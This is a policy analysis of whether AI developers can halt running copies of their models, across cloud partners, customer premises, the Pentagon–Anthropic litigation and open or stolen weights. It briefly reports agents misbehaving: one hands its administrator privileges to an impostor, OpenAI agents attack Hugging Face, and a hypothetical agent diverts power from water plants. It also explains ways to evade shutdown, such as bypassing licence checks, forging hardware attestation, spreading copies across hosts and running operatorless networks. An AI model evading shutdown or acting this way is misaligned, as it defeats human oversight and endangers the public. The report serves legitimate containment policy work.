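Establishing high reliability takes many drills. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that a site is at least 99 percent reliable, a developer would need 299 drills without a failure. Monthly drills at 20 similar sites would reach that number in about 15 months, but a single failure would make more drills necessary.

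Someone outside the company should check the results, because a developer may mistakenly believe that it has stopped everything, as OpenAI apparently did in July before it shut down the last research checkpoint. An inspector could compare chip activity, network traffic and electricity use before and after a drill, instead of relying on the software that reported success.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives another reason for outside checks. He rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they run, and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But he judged that these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. So even if a shutdown command works well when a developer chooses to use it, a regulator has little assurance that the copies would be halted if the developer refused.

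### Keeping hospitals and utilities running

The faster a shutdown works, the less time customers have to prepare for it. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators must do in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a leak. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

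SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt essential services, but any delay for those services lengthens the full shutdown. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 copies serve hospitals and get an hour's grace, while the rest stop in five minutes. The developer has halted 99 percent of its copies within five minutes, but full shutdown still takes an hour. If the hospital copies are the dangerous ones, the grace period leaves them running for that hour.

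A fast shutdown command is also attractive to attackers. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A similar trick against a whole fleet could cut off every hospital that relies on it. The developer therefore has to verify who is giving the order, using controls that the model can't alter, and this will take some time.

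Moving essential customers to another model would reduce the conflict. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June withdrawal, so customers whose software could use one of them could keep working. The substitute might be less capable, though. Axios reported that the loss of Fable and Mythos weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

Another model is no help if it has the same fault and must stop too. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when their AI systems are down. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to triage patients but would not have to work at its normal speed. He found no existing rule that requires these institutions to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

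## Who can stop copies held by cloud partners and customers?

Once a developer has given its weights to another company, it can stop the copies there only if that company helps or the developer has kept a technical way to shut them down. The custody version of the shutdown test covers these copies if the developer "controls" them. SB 1047 used that word without defining it.

### Two meanings of control

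American courts have also argued over the word "control" for decades. In a civil lawsuit, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Control is the most disputed of the three because it can cover documents that someone else holds, and federal courts disagree about when it does.

Some courts hold that a party controls a document only if it has a legal right to obtain it on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by its Swiss affiliate, because the Swiss firm, though part of the same international network, could lawfully have refused to hand them over. Other courts, including many in New York, ask whether the party has the practical ability to get the document. Under that test, a company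 might control the papers of a sister company that always sends whatever it asks for, even if no contract requires this. These courts generally accept a legal right as well, so their test is broader.

Applying either test to copies of a model is only an analogy. SB 1047 never took effect, so no court had to decide what its shutdown duty covered. The analogy is also loose, because a litigant needs one copy of a document, usually within weeks, while a developer would have to stop every copy of a model, perhaps within minutes. For each running copy, it helps to ask separately whether the developer has a right to have it stopped and whether the developer could actually get it stopped. The answers below are typical, though a contract could change most of them.

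| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Legal right to stop the copy | Practical ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the copy on rented machines | Developer | Yes | Yes, while its cloud account works |
| Partner hosts the model and sells access | Partner | If the contract gives one | Usually by asking the partner |
| Customer runs the copy on its premises | Customer | If the contract gives one | Through a licence check or withheld keys, if there are any |
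| Government runs the copy on a disconnected network | Government | If the contract gives one, but hard to enforce | None |

On the practical reading, control means the practical ability to halt a copy, so C (the copies the developer controls) is nearly the same set as S (those it can halt in time). The developer could still fail the shutdown test by being slow or by keeping a poor list, but not because a copy was out of its reach. It could even reduce its duties by giving up the ability to stop some copies. If the developer of the earlier hypothetical fleet removed a remote cutoff from the 1,000 copies on customers' premises, those copies would leave C, and the developer would pass the test even though it could no longer stop them.

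The legal reading avoids that problem, because a copy stays in C as long as the contract gives the developer a right to stop it. If the contracts with cloud partners gave the developer that right and the contracts with customers did not, the developer would have to account for 8,500 of the 10,000 copies. But a developer can avoid this duty too, by signing contracts that omit the right. A regulator who wanted the custody version to have much effect would therefore have to specify which rights the developer must obtain before it hands over the weights.

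### What the service documents reveal

Contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly private, but some customer documentation describes who runs the models. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts run by its own staff, and the model's developer has no access to those accounts. So Amazon can halt those copies itself, while the developer has to ask Amazon to halt them.

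Two cloud services that look alike to a customer can differ in whether the developer can stop the copies itself. When Microsoft began selling access to Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's documentation. Microsoft handled billing and customer access. A rule covering all "models sold through cloud partners" would treat this arrangement the same as one in which the partner runs the models, although the developer could stop the copies itself only in the first.

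Partners seem to cooperate when they have to. Fable 5 was delayed in returning to cloud companies' platforms after the June 2026 withdrawal, which implies that the partners had stopped offering it. But a government order is a stronger reason to comply than a supplier's request, and the partners may have kept the weights loaded even after they stopped offering the model.

When a developer rents machines, the cloud company can also stop the copies running on them by suspending the developer's account or cutting the power. This gives the developer a useful backup in an emergency, and SB 1047's duty on cluster operators would have required large hosts to prepare for such a shutdown.

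Some customers want no outside connection at all. For them, Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which runs on the customer's premises without any link to Google or the internet. Google has offered its Gemini models on this version since 2025, but it can't send a shutdown command to the copies running there.

### Expiring licences

A developer can keep some control over remote copies by giving them temporary licences to run. The serving software checks for a valid licence, which the developer renews for as long as it wants the copy to run. While the customer is connected, the developer can also order the copy to stop immediately. If that order can't get through, the copy stops when its licence expires.

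Suppose each licence lasts *L* hours and the software renews it every *r* hours. If the connection fails, the copy runs for another *L* − *r* to *L* hours. With a 24-hour licence renewed every hour, a customer can keep running the copy through a 23-hour network failure, but the developer may have to wait up to a day for the copy to stop, as with the expiring chip authorisations described earlier.

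No choice of *L* removes this conflict, because the time a customer's copy can keep running through a network failure is also the time the developer may have to wait for it to stop. A hospital that wanted to survive a three-day outage would need a licence lasting more than three days, and the developer could not promise to stop its copy any sooner if the connection was down. A ship that spent two months out of contact would need a licence of more than two months, which would leave the developer with hardly any ability to shut down its copy.

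Licence checks also depend on the customer's honesty. An administrator who controls the machine can block the order to stop, turn back the clock, or remove the check from the serving software. If the weights are an ordinary file, the administrator can load them into other software without the check. A simple licence is therefore poor protection against a customer who refuses to act, though it works well when a customer only forgets.

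### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

Encryption makes refusal harder. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can protect data from the owner of the machine while they process it, and a developer can use this to decide where its weights run:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file.
2. When the customer starts a copy, the hardware produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded.
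3. The developer's key server compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software.
4. If everything matches, the server sends a key that only that hardware can use.
5. The hardware decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the customer's administrators can't read.

This arrangement helps a developer list copies as well as halt them, because the key server records each start. If the developer knew of 1,000 customer copies only from old sales contracts, it could use those records to count how many were running, provided the approved software also reported when each copy stopped.

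But withholding the key, like sealing a stored file, prevents only new starts, and a running copy may not restart for months. To halt it, the developer has to approve only software that needs regular permission to keep running. This brings back the conflict over network failures, but the customer can no longer remove the check, because altered software would produce a different report and get no key.

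The protection is not perfect. *TEE.fail*, an attack that academic researchers published in 2025, uses a cheap device to read a server's memory traffic and forge the reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer who holds the machine has. A hostile intelligence service might try it, though most banks never would.

On a disconnected network, the scheme loses most of its value for the developer because the customer decides which copies start. Either the customer operates the key server inside the network, or the developer must supply the keys in advance.

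A developer could instead train the model to stop work when it receives a certain message, but should assume that this training will not last. Customers often fine-tune their copies, and Ansari concludes that fine-tuning defeats controls inside a model, while controls in the surrounding platform can survive. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the US Defense Department also needs AI systems that it can modify and upgrade.

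### A promise to stop on notice

The simplest tool is a contract clause that requires the partner or customer to halt its copies when the developer tells it to. The clause needs no special hardware and works even on a disconnected network, as long as the developer can get a message to someone in charge.

Ordinary termination clauses are a poor substitute for a shutdown clause. Meta's licence for its Llama models, one of the few such contracts that are public, lets Meta end the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence gives Meta no right to stop a user who has obeyed every term, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. A shutdown clause would have to apply without a breach, set a deadline in minutes or hours, and require the customer to confirm how many copies it had halted.

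If the customer refuses to shut down its copies, the developer has to go to court. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, sometimes faster, but the copies keep running until the customer obeys. If the customer is the US government and it breaks the contract, the developer can usually claim money but generally can't get an order forcing the government to perform the contract. So under the legal-right reading, a clause might give a developer control of a government copy that it has no means of stopping.

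### Putting the duty on the developer, the operator or both

A developer is usually the first to learn that a model has a serious fault, and it can write the right to stop copies into every contract. Making the developer solely responsible gives it a strong reason to do so. But a developer that had to be able to halt every copy could not lawfully supply a network it couldn't reach. Some people would welcome that restriction, though it amounts to a ban on leading models for a military or hospital that needs to work without outside connections.

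The operator, meaning whoever runs the machines, has the opposite strengths. A bank with 20 copies on its own servers can stop them all by cutting the power, even if its internet connection is down. But the bank may not know that the model is misbehaving somewhere else. If the model approves its loans, stopping the copies would also interrupt its lending, so the bank has a good reason to wait for more evidence.

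For this reason, Ansari distinguishes the developer from the "deployer" that serves the model, from users, and from people who fine-tune it. He draws on earlier work proposing that cloud companies keep records and enforce rules, because they already allocate the hardware. This would suit a large partner such as Amazon better than a customer such as a bank, which would be keeping records on itself.

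Sharing the duty seems the best of the three, if the law divides it clearly. The developer would have to keep a list of operators, warn them all, and refuse to supply anyone who wouldn't accept the clause. Each operator would have to stop its own copies by the deadline and report back. As with a developer's own sites, the slowest operator would set the total time, and each extra operator would add another chance of failure. If each of 60 operators has a 98 percent chance of answering the phone at night, the chance that all of them answer is about 30 percent. Automatic orders should therefore go out first, followed by calls to the sites that don't respond.

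A shared duty departs from the original shutdown test, under which one developer is responsible for everything. It would be odd to punish the developer if an operator ignored a proper notice. But the copies would still be running, so the result should count as a failure whoever was to blame, because the test is supposed to measure whether somebody can stop them.

### The Pentagon and Claude

All of this assumes that the customer might accept a shutdown switch controlled by someone else. The US military saw even the possibility of such a switch as a threat, and its dispute with Anthropic produced the best public record of what a developer can do to copies it has handed over.

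According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) used versions called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk".

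#### What each side said about remote shutdown

The department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a declaration to the court on March 17, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the department's use of the model.

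Anthropic replied that it could not do this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in a declaration that the company only supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and that once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it.

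The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor assigns risk scores to requests, but it can't interrupt the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions on military use, which existed only in the contract.

The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, dated March 24, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to deployed models "is not DoW's true concern". They worried instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Judge Rita Lin treated Anthropic's lack of such access as undisputed.

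For the shutdown test, that is the most useful finding in the case. Anthropic told a court that it could not halt its copies on the systems of an important customer, the department, which stopped contesting the point despite having every incentive to prove otherwise. Those copies alone would make Anthropic fail the universal version, unless it could get the department to stop them on request. Under the custody version, they would not count if control means practical ability. If control means a legal right, whether they count depends on contracts that are not public.

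#### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that Congress had aimed this law at hidden attacks, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Any vendor of a "black box" model could in theory tamper with an update, so she saw no technological reason to single out Anthropic.

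On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. The risks covered by that law include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design, operation or maintenance so as to "deny" its function. The majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

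The majority could rule against Anthropic without finding that it had a remote switch. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny about the opinion, reports that Anthropic denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national-security functions.

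This kind of influence does not give Anthropic the power to stop a copy. If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse some military task, or supplied no next model, the copies already on the department's systems would keep working as before. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Anthropic could carry out a full shutdown.

The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision does affect whether a developer would want the ability to stop copies held by cloud partners and customers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A remote shutdown switch fits those definitions far more closely than a contract term does. A developer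 that kept one to satisfy a shutdown test would give the department a reason to exclude its products.

The conflict is avoidable. The 2018 law permits but doesn't require the department to exclude a supplier, and the Secretary must first determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The department could accept a switch on some systems and refuse it on others. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, so under her reading it would not apply to an openly agreed switch. Congress could also settle the matter by stating in any shutdown law that complying with it does not make a supplier a security risk.

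The September 25 decision was the latest ruling as of late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Judge Lin's decision.

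#### Whether the department's fear was reasonable

An army has good reason to avoid equipment that a supplier can switch off during a battle. Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the appeal, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic had no such switch, which weakens his argument, but it is still a fair objection to requiring one.

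Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the government may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and objects only to the use of a law against sabotage. So both sides could have agreed that a customer who rejects a vendor's conditions should buy from someone else. But switching suppliers does little to help with a shutdown test, because the department's new model might be one that nobody outside the military can stop.

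The dispute also shows how weak a contractual right can be against a determined government. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A developer that told such a customer to halt its copies could expect a similar response. Ansari found no adequate mechanism for governing running models when the deployer is a highly capable state.

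Customers could stop using Claude quickly when they wanted to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block on access to Claude after Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. These steps cut off an agency's staff but did not necessarily halt any copy. The Department of War, which relied on Claude more heavily, gave its offices 180 days to remove it. That period allowed for an orderly replacement, and the department could presumably have stopped using Claude sooner in an emergency.

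### Customers who ask for a switch

Some companies want more shutdown powers in their contracts. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes customers who ask AI vendors for something like a kill switch before any law requires one, because they worry about a vendor's system going wrong inside their business. Larger companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use, so they want to be able to intervene once they find out.

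The model usually runs on someone else's machine, so these customers can't unplug it and need the vendor to build them a control. Like the hospital's stop button under the EU AI Act, that control would usually end only the customer's own sessions or turn off a feature. A regulator therefore shouldn't count these clauses as evidence that a developer could pass the shutdown test.

Bhargava expects the main technical burden to fall on the companies that develop leading models, with other companies building on what they provide. This makes sense for hosted services but works less well for a copy on the customer's premises, because any stopping mechanism has to be in the software or hardware that runs the weights. A customer who chooses that software has to provide the mechanism.

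These companies and the Pentagon both want to control the shutdown of their copies themselves. A contract could give them that control and also require them to use it when the developer reports a dangerous fault. A bank might well agree, particularly if the developer had to give reasons and offer a substitute model. The Pentagon probably wouldn't. Michael complained that Anthropic expected officials to call for permission before making an exception to its rules, and an obligation to stop when Anthropic called them would be considerably harder to accept.

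## Can copies made from public or stolen weights be stopped?

When a bank runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer has a contract with the bank and a way to contact it. The developer usually has neither with someone who downloads published weights, and has neither with someone who steals them. SB 1047 left downloaded and stolen copies out of its shutdown duty. The universal version of the shutdown test includes them, so a developer can pass it only by finding and halting copies held by people it has never dealt with.

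### Why a developer can't recall a download

Downloading a model's weights creates a complete copy that the recipient can run without an account, key or connection to the developer. If the developer later deletes the original file, nobody can download it from that page again, but the recipient's copy remains.

The recipient's copy may then lead to many more. Other sites mirror the file. Volunteers compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper machines, and companies fine-tune it on their own data. A hash search for the original file would miss the compressed and fine-tuned versions. Someone can also carry the file on a drive into a network with no outside connection.

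The developer often has no legal right to recall the weights either. The Chinese company Alibaba released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence to anyone who follows its terms. Alibaba doesn't control those copies, either legally or in practice.

### How many copies of Qwen are there?

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months and had made over 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. Some of the gap may come from downloads on Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count. Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, said that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared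 each day in the first seven months of the year.

None of these figures measures the number of running copies. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, which inflates the total, while a company can start a thousand copies from one download. Most downloads are of tiny models, for which hardly anyone would want an emergency shutdown. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report, attributes 83 percent of all-time downloads to models with under a billion parameters (another word for weights) and 1 percent to models with over 100 billion.

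GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released on September 4, 2026, is a more relevant case. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads about a week later. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that month that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably this one, could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If only one download in a thousand led to a lasting copy, about 410 copies would remain after Zhipu deleted its own.

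The developer's own files matter even less because other people publish derivatives of them. A news.baeke.info summary (2026) of Hugging Face's data counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format people use to run models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of these, so deleting the team's files would leave 28,477.

### LLaMA, Miqu and WizardLM-2

Developers have lost control of their weights several times. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download files from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the weights kept circulating, and by mid-March hobbyists were running the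 smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for public download.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. He suggested that the uploader give Mistral credit, and the file stayed online. Other users converted it and merged it with other models. Mistral hardly tried to get Miqu back, so the case is poor evidence about whether a determined effort would have worked.

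Microsoft had a better chance of stopping copies of WizardLM-2. One of its research teams published the model in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying it had forgotten a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. But users had already saved the files, and the licence allowed them to repost them. The largest published version was soon back on Hugging Face under other people's accounts, and commercial services sold access to it.

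None of these models was dangerous enough for a government to join the search. A criminal ban on possessing certain weights would probably persuade most companies to delete them, and large hosting sites would remove them quickly. It would have less effect on people who didn't want to comply. Film studios have pursued illegal copies of their films for decades, and those copies are still easy to find.

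### One copy or a thousand

Running a large model takes expensive chips, and the total cost depends on how many copies the operator wants.

Take Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026. It has 952 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn. At one byte each, a common level of compression, they occupy 952 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips is

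952 ÷ 141 ≈ 6.8, or seven chips.

In practice, an operator would use a standard server with eight chips. Its 1,128 gigabytes of memory would leave 176 for the text the model is working on. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on four chips, usually with some loss of quality.

The table assumes that a copy can serve 50 agent sessions at once, that a chip rents for $3 an hour, and that a full server draws about 10 kilowatts.

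| | One private copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 8,000 |
| Electricity, before cooling | 10 kilowatts | 10 megawatts |
| Rent per hour | $24 | $24,000 |
| Rent per year | $210,000 | $210 million |
| Sessions at once | 50 | 50,000 |

A private copy drawing ten kilowatts, roughly what eight households use, could run in an office building without anyone noticing. An operator couldn't easily hide a ten-megawatt load, enough to supply a small town, in one place.

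*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing a model's weights does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale takes specialised chips. Few people can afford these chips, and most are in large clusters where a government can intervene. The argument is convincing when applied to someone who wants to run a popular chatbot from stolen weights.

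It is less reassuring against someone who needs only a few copies. At 50 sessions per copy, the 700 or so OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed 14 copies, running on 112 chips that rent for $336 an hour in total. A more recent kind of attack, in South Korea, doesn't require a data centre full of copies either. The House Homeland Security Committee says intruders breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions there within days in September and October 2026. Public reports said the attacker had used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

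### Cloud companies, data centres and chips

When an operator rents its chips, the cloud company can stop the copies even if the model's developer can't. For example, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the House committees' findings, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the machines of US-based service providers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba, Qwen's developer, would have no contract to invoke if it wanted the models stopped. But Airbnb or its providers could stop them, and a US official with the necessary legal authority would know which companies to order to do so.

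A cloud company will find it harder to stop prohibited copies if the customer hides what it is running. A prohibited model may use chips in much the same way as a permitted one, and an operator can spread its copies among many hosts. Kryś and colleagues describe a similar tactic in training, where a developer divides a large run among several cloud companies so that none sees its full size. Copies are even easier to divide than a training run because they don't have to exchange data. An operator could put five copies with each of 200 hosts, and each host would see an ordinary customer renting 40 chips.

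The next option is to control the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives preliminary ratings of the technical readiness of many possible controls. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that real use would take significant work, and "low" that the control has no working prototype or that important parts of it are undefined.

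| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at data centres | High |
| Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Usage limits built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

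The controls that are ready work mainly on large data centres, where an operator would put a thousand copies. Most of the controls that might work on a private copy in an office are not ready.

Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to function, and that they steer small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them. Both measures would make it easier to find the hardware running an unauthorised copy. But existing chips lack the location feature, and smuggled ones may have no sales records. Chips would also have to do more than report their location, because an inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know which model it is running.

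Under Barnett's plan for restraining AI, the authorities would mainly monitor large clusters, because training a leading model requires one. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to monitor any cluster capable of running it. For a model the size of Inkling, that means monitoring single servers, and universities, hospitals and ordinary companies own a great many of them. Barnett thinks containment may then be prohibitively difficult, and that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. This seems right for private copies, though a government could still prevent most large commercial services from using the model.

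### Networks that nobody runs

Even the large operations might become harder to stop if they had no operator. Kryś and colleagues describe projects that pool volunteers' computers around the world to train a model. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate without a central server, and there is no company to receive a shutdown order. If one machine fails, the rest reorganise and accept a replacement, so switching off any single machine would not stop the network. No training network was fully peer-to-peer when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, but some startups had trained models with around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

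Spreading the work across many sites suits training a large model better than running one. Each site can train its own copy and compare results with the others only occasionally. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised every 38 minutes. But if volunteers split one running copy among their computers, the computation for every token has to pass through all of them in turn.

For Inkling, the volunteers would need at least 40 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each handover between cards took 50 milliseconds, a token would take two seconds and a 500-token answer almost 17 minutes. The network would be too slow for a chatbot, but it could work on many requests at once, so it might be useful for jobs that can wait.

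A network of servers that each ran a complete copy would avoid the delay. The servers would share only a list of addresses, so that requests could reach whichever was free. The hardware would cost as much as before, but the authorities would have to find every server. Volunteers have supplied hardware on a large scale before. Folding@Home, a project that simulated proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although Kryś and colleagues caution that AI uses chips differently. Smaller models are harder to shut down because each volunteer can run a whole copy on one graphics card.

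### Finding a stolen copy

Theft may produce fewer copies than publication. A government or criminal group that has stolen a leading model has good reason not to share it. The developer also has legal grounds to stop the copying, unlike a company that has released its weights under an irrevocable licence. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights spreading further if only a limited group has them, though it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

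Investigators first have to find the copy. If it attacks other computers, they can follow the traffic back to a network address, as Hugging Face did when it identified an OpenAI server. They can then ask the hosting company who rents the machine. This works badly if the operator routes the traffic through hijacked computers or uses a host in a country that won't help. If the thief uses the model offline to write malicious software, there is no traffic from the model to follow.

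Sometimes the thief sells access to the model. Investigators can then send it questions and compare its answers with the original's. A close match is evidence that the service runs the same model, but it doesn't show where the machines are.

A model that had copied itself to outside servers would present the same difficulties, and might move again when it noticed the search. Barnett cites RAND research into extreme responses to such a system, including shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against a pulse. They would also do enormous damage to everyone else, so being able to use them is a poor way to satisfy a shutdown test.

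### Weights with a lock or a label

One remedy would be to publish weights that the developer could later disable. The weights themselves would have to be useless without something the developer controls, because users could bypass a licence check in the serving software as easily as a customer's administrator can.

Barnett and colleagues describe models that would run only on particular hardware, so a thief without that hardware could do little with the weights. They rate the idea's readiness as low. It is also hard to combine with open release. If users can read the working weights from the machine's memory, they can save an unlocked copy. The protected hardware described earlier for customers' copies can prevent that, but it also keeps users from inspecting or freely modifying the model, and letting them do so is much of the reason for publishing it.

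Other researchers have tried to make published models resist harmful fine-tuning, an approach Barnett and colleagues also rate as low in readiness. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a training method whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the further training could defeat the method. The House Homeland Security Committee says stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Resistance to all harmful fine-tuning would make a model safer to publish, but it would not make the published copies any easier to recall.

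Labels are more practical than locks, but they only help identify a copy and can't stop it from running. Mensch said the leaked Miqu file carried a watermark. If a developer gives each customer a slightly different version of the weights, it can work out whose copy has leaked, which might deter careless customers. With an open release, everyone downloads the same file, so a label can identify the model but not the person running it. Some labels survive ordinary fine-tuning, but it is much harder for a label to survive someone who knows about it and tries to remove it.

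### Why people want models that nobody can recall

For many users, the developer's inability to stop a copy is an advantage. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in a single evening in June 2026. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept working, whatever the developer or its government decided. It can also keep the same version for years and process private data without sharing it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives privacy and control over such decisions as reasons for the growing use of open models.

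Some of the uses would be hard to support any other way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla promotes open software, so it picks sympathetic examples, but the examples are real.

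Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same version without asking the developer's permission. But Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Open models are also commercially competitive. Mozilla found that on September 1 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index of model ability, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every round of releases. Even two critics, the House chairmen who wrote to DoorDash, recognised that companies may choose Chinese open models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. Their letter appears in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate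 DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

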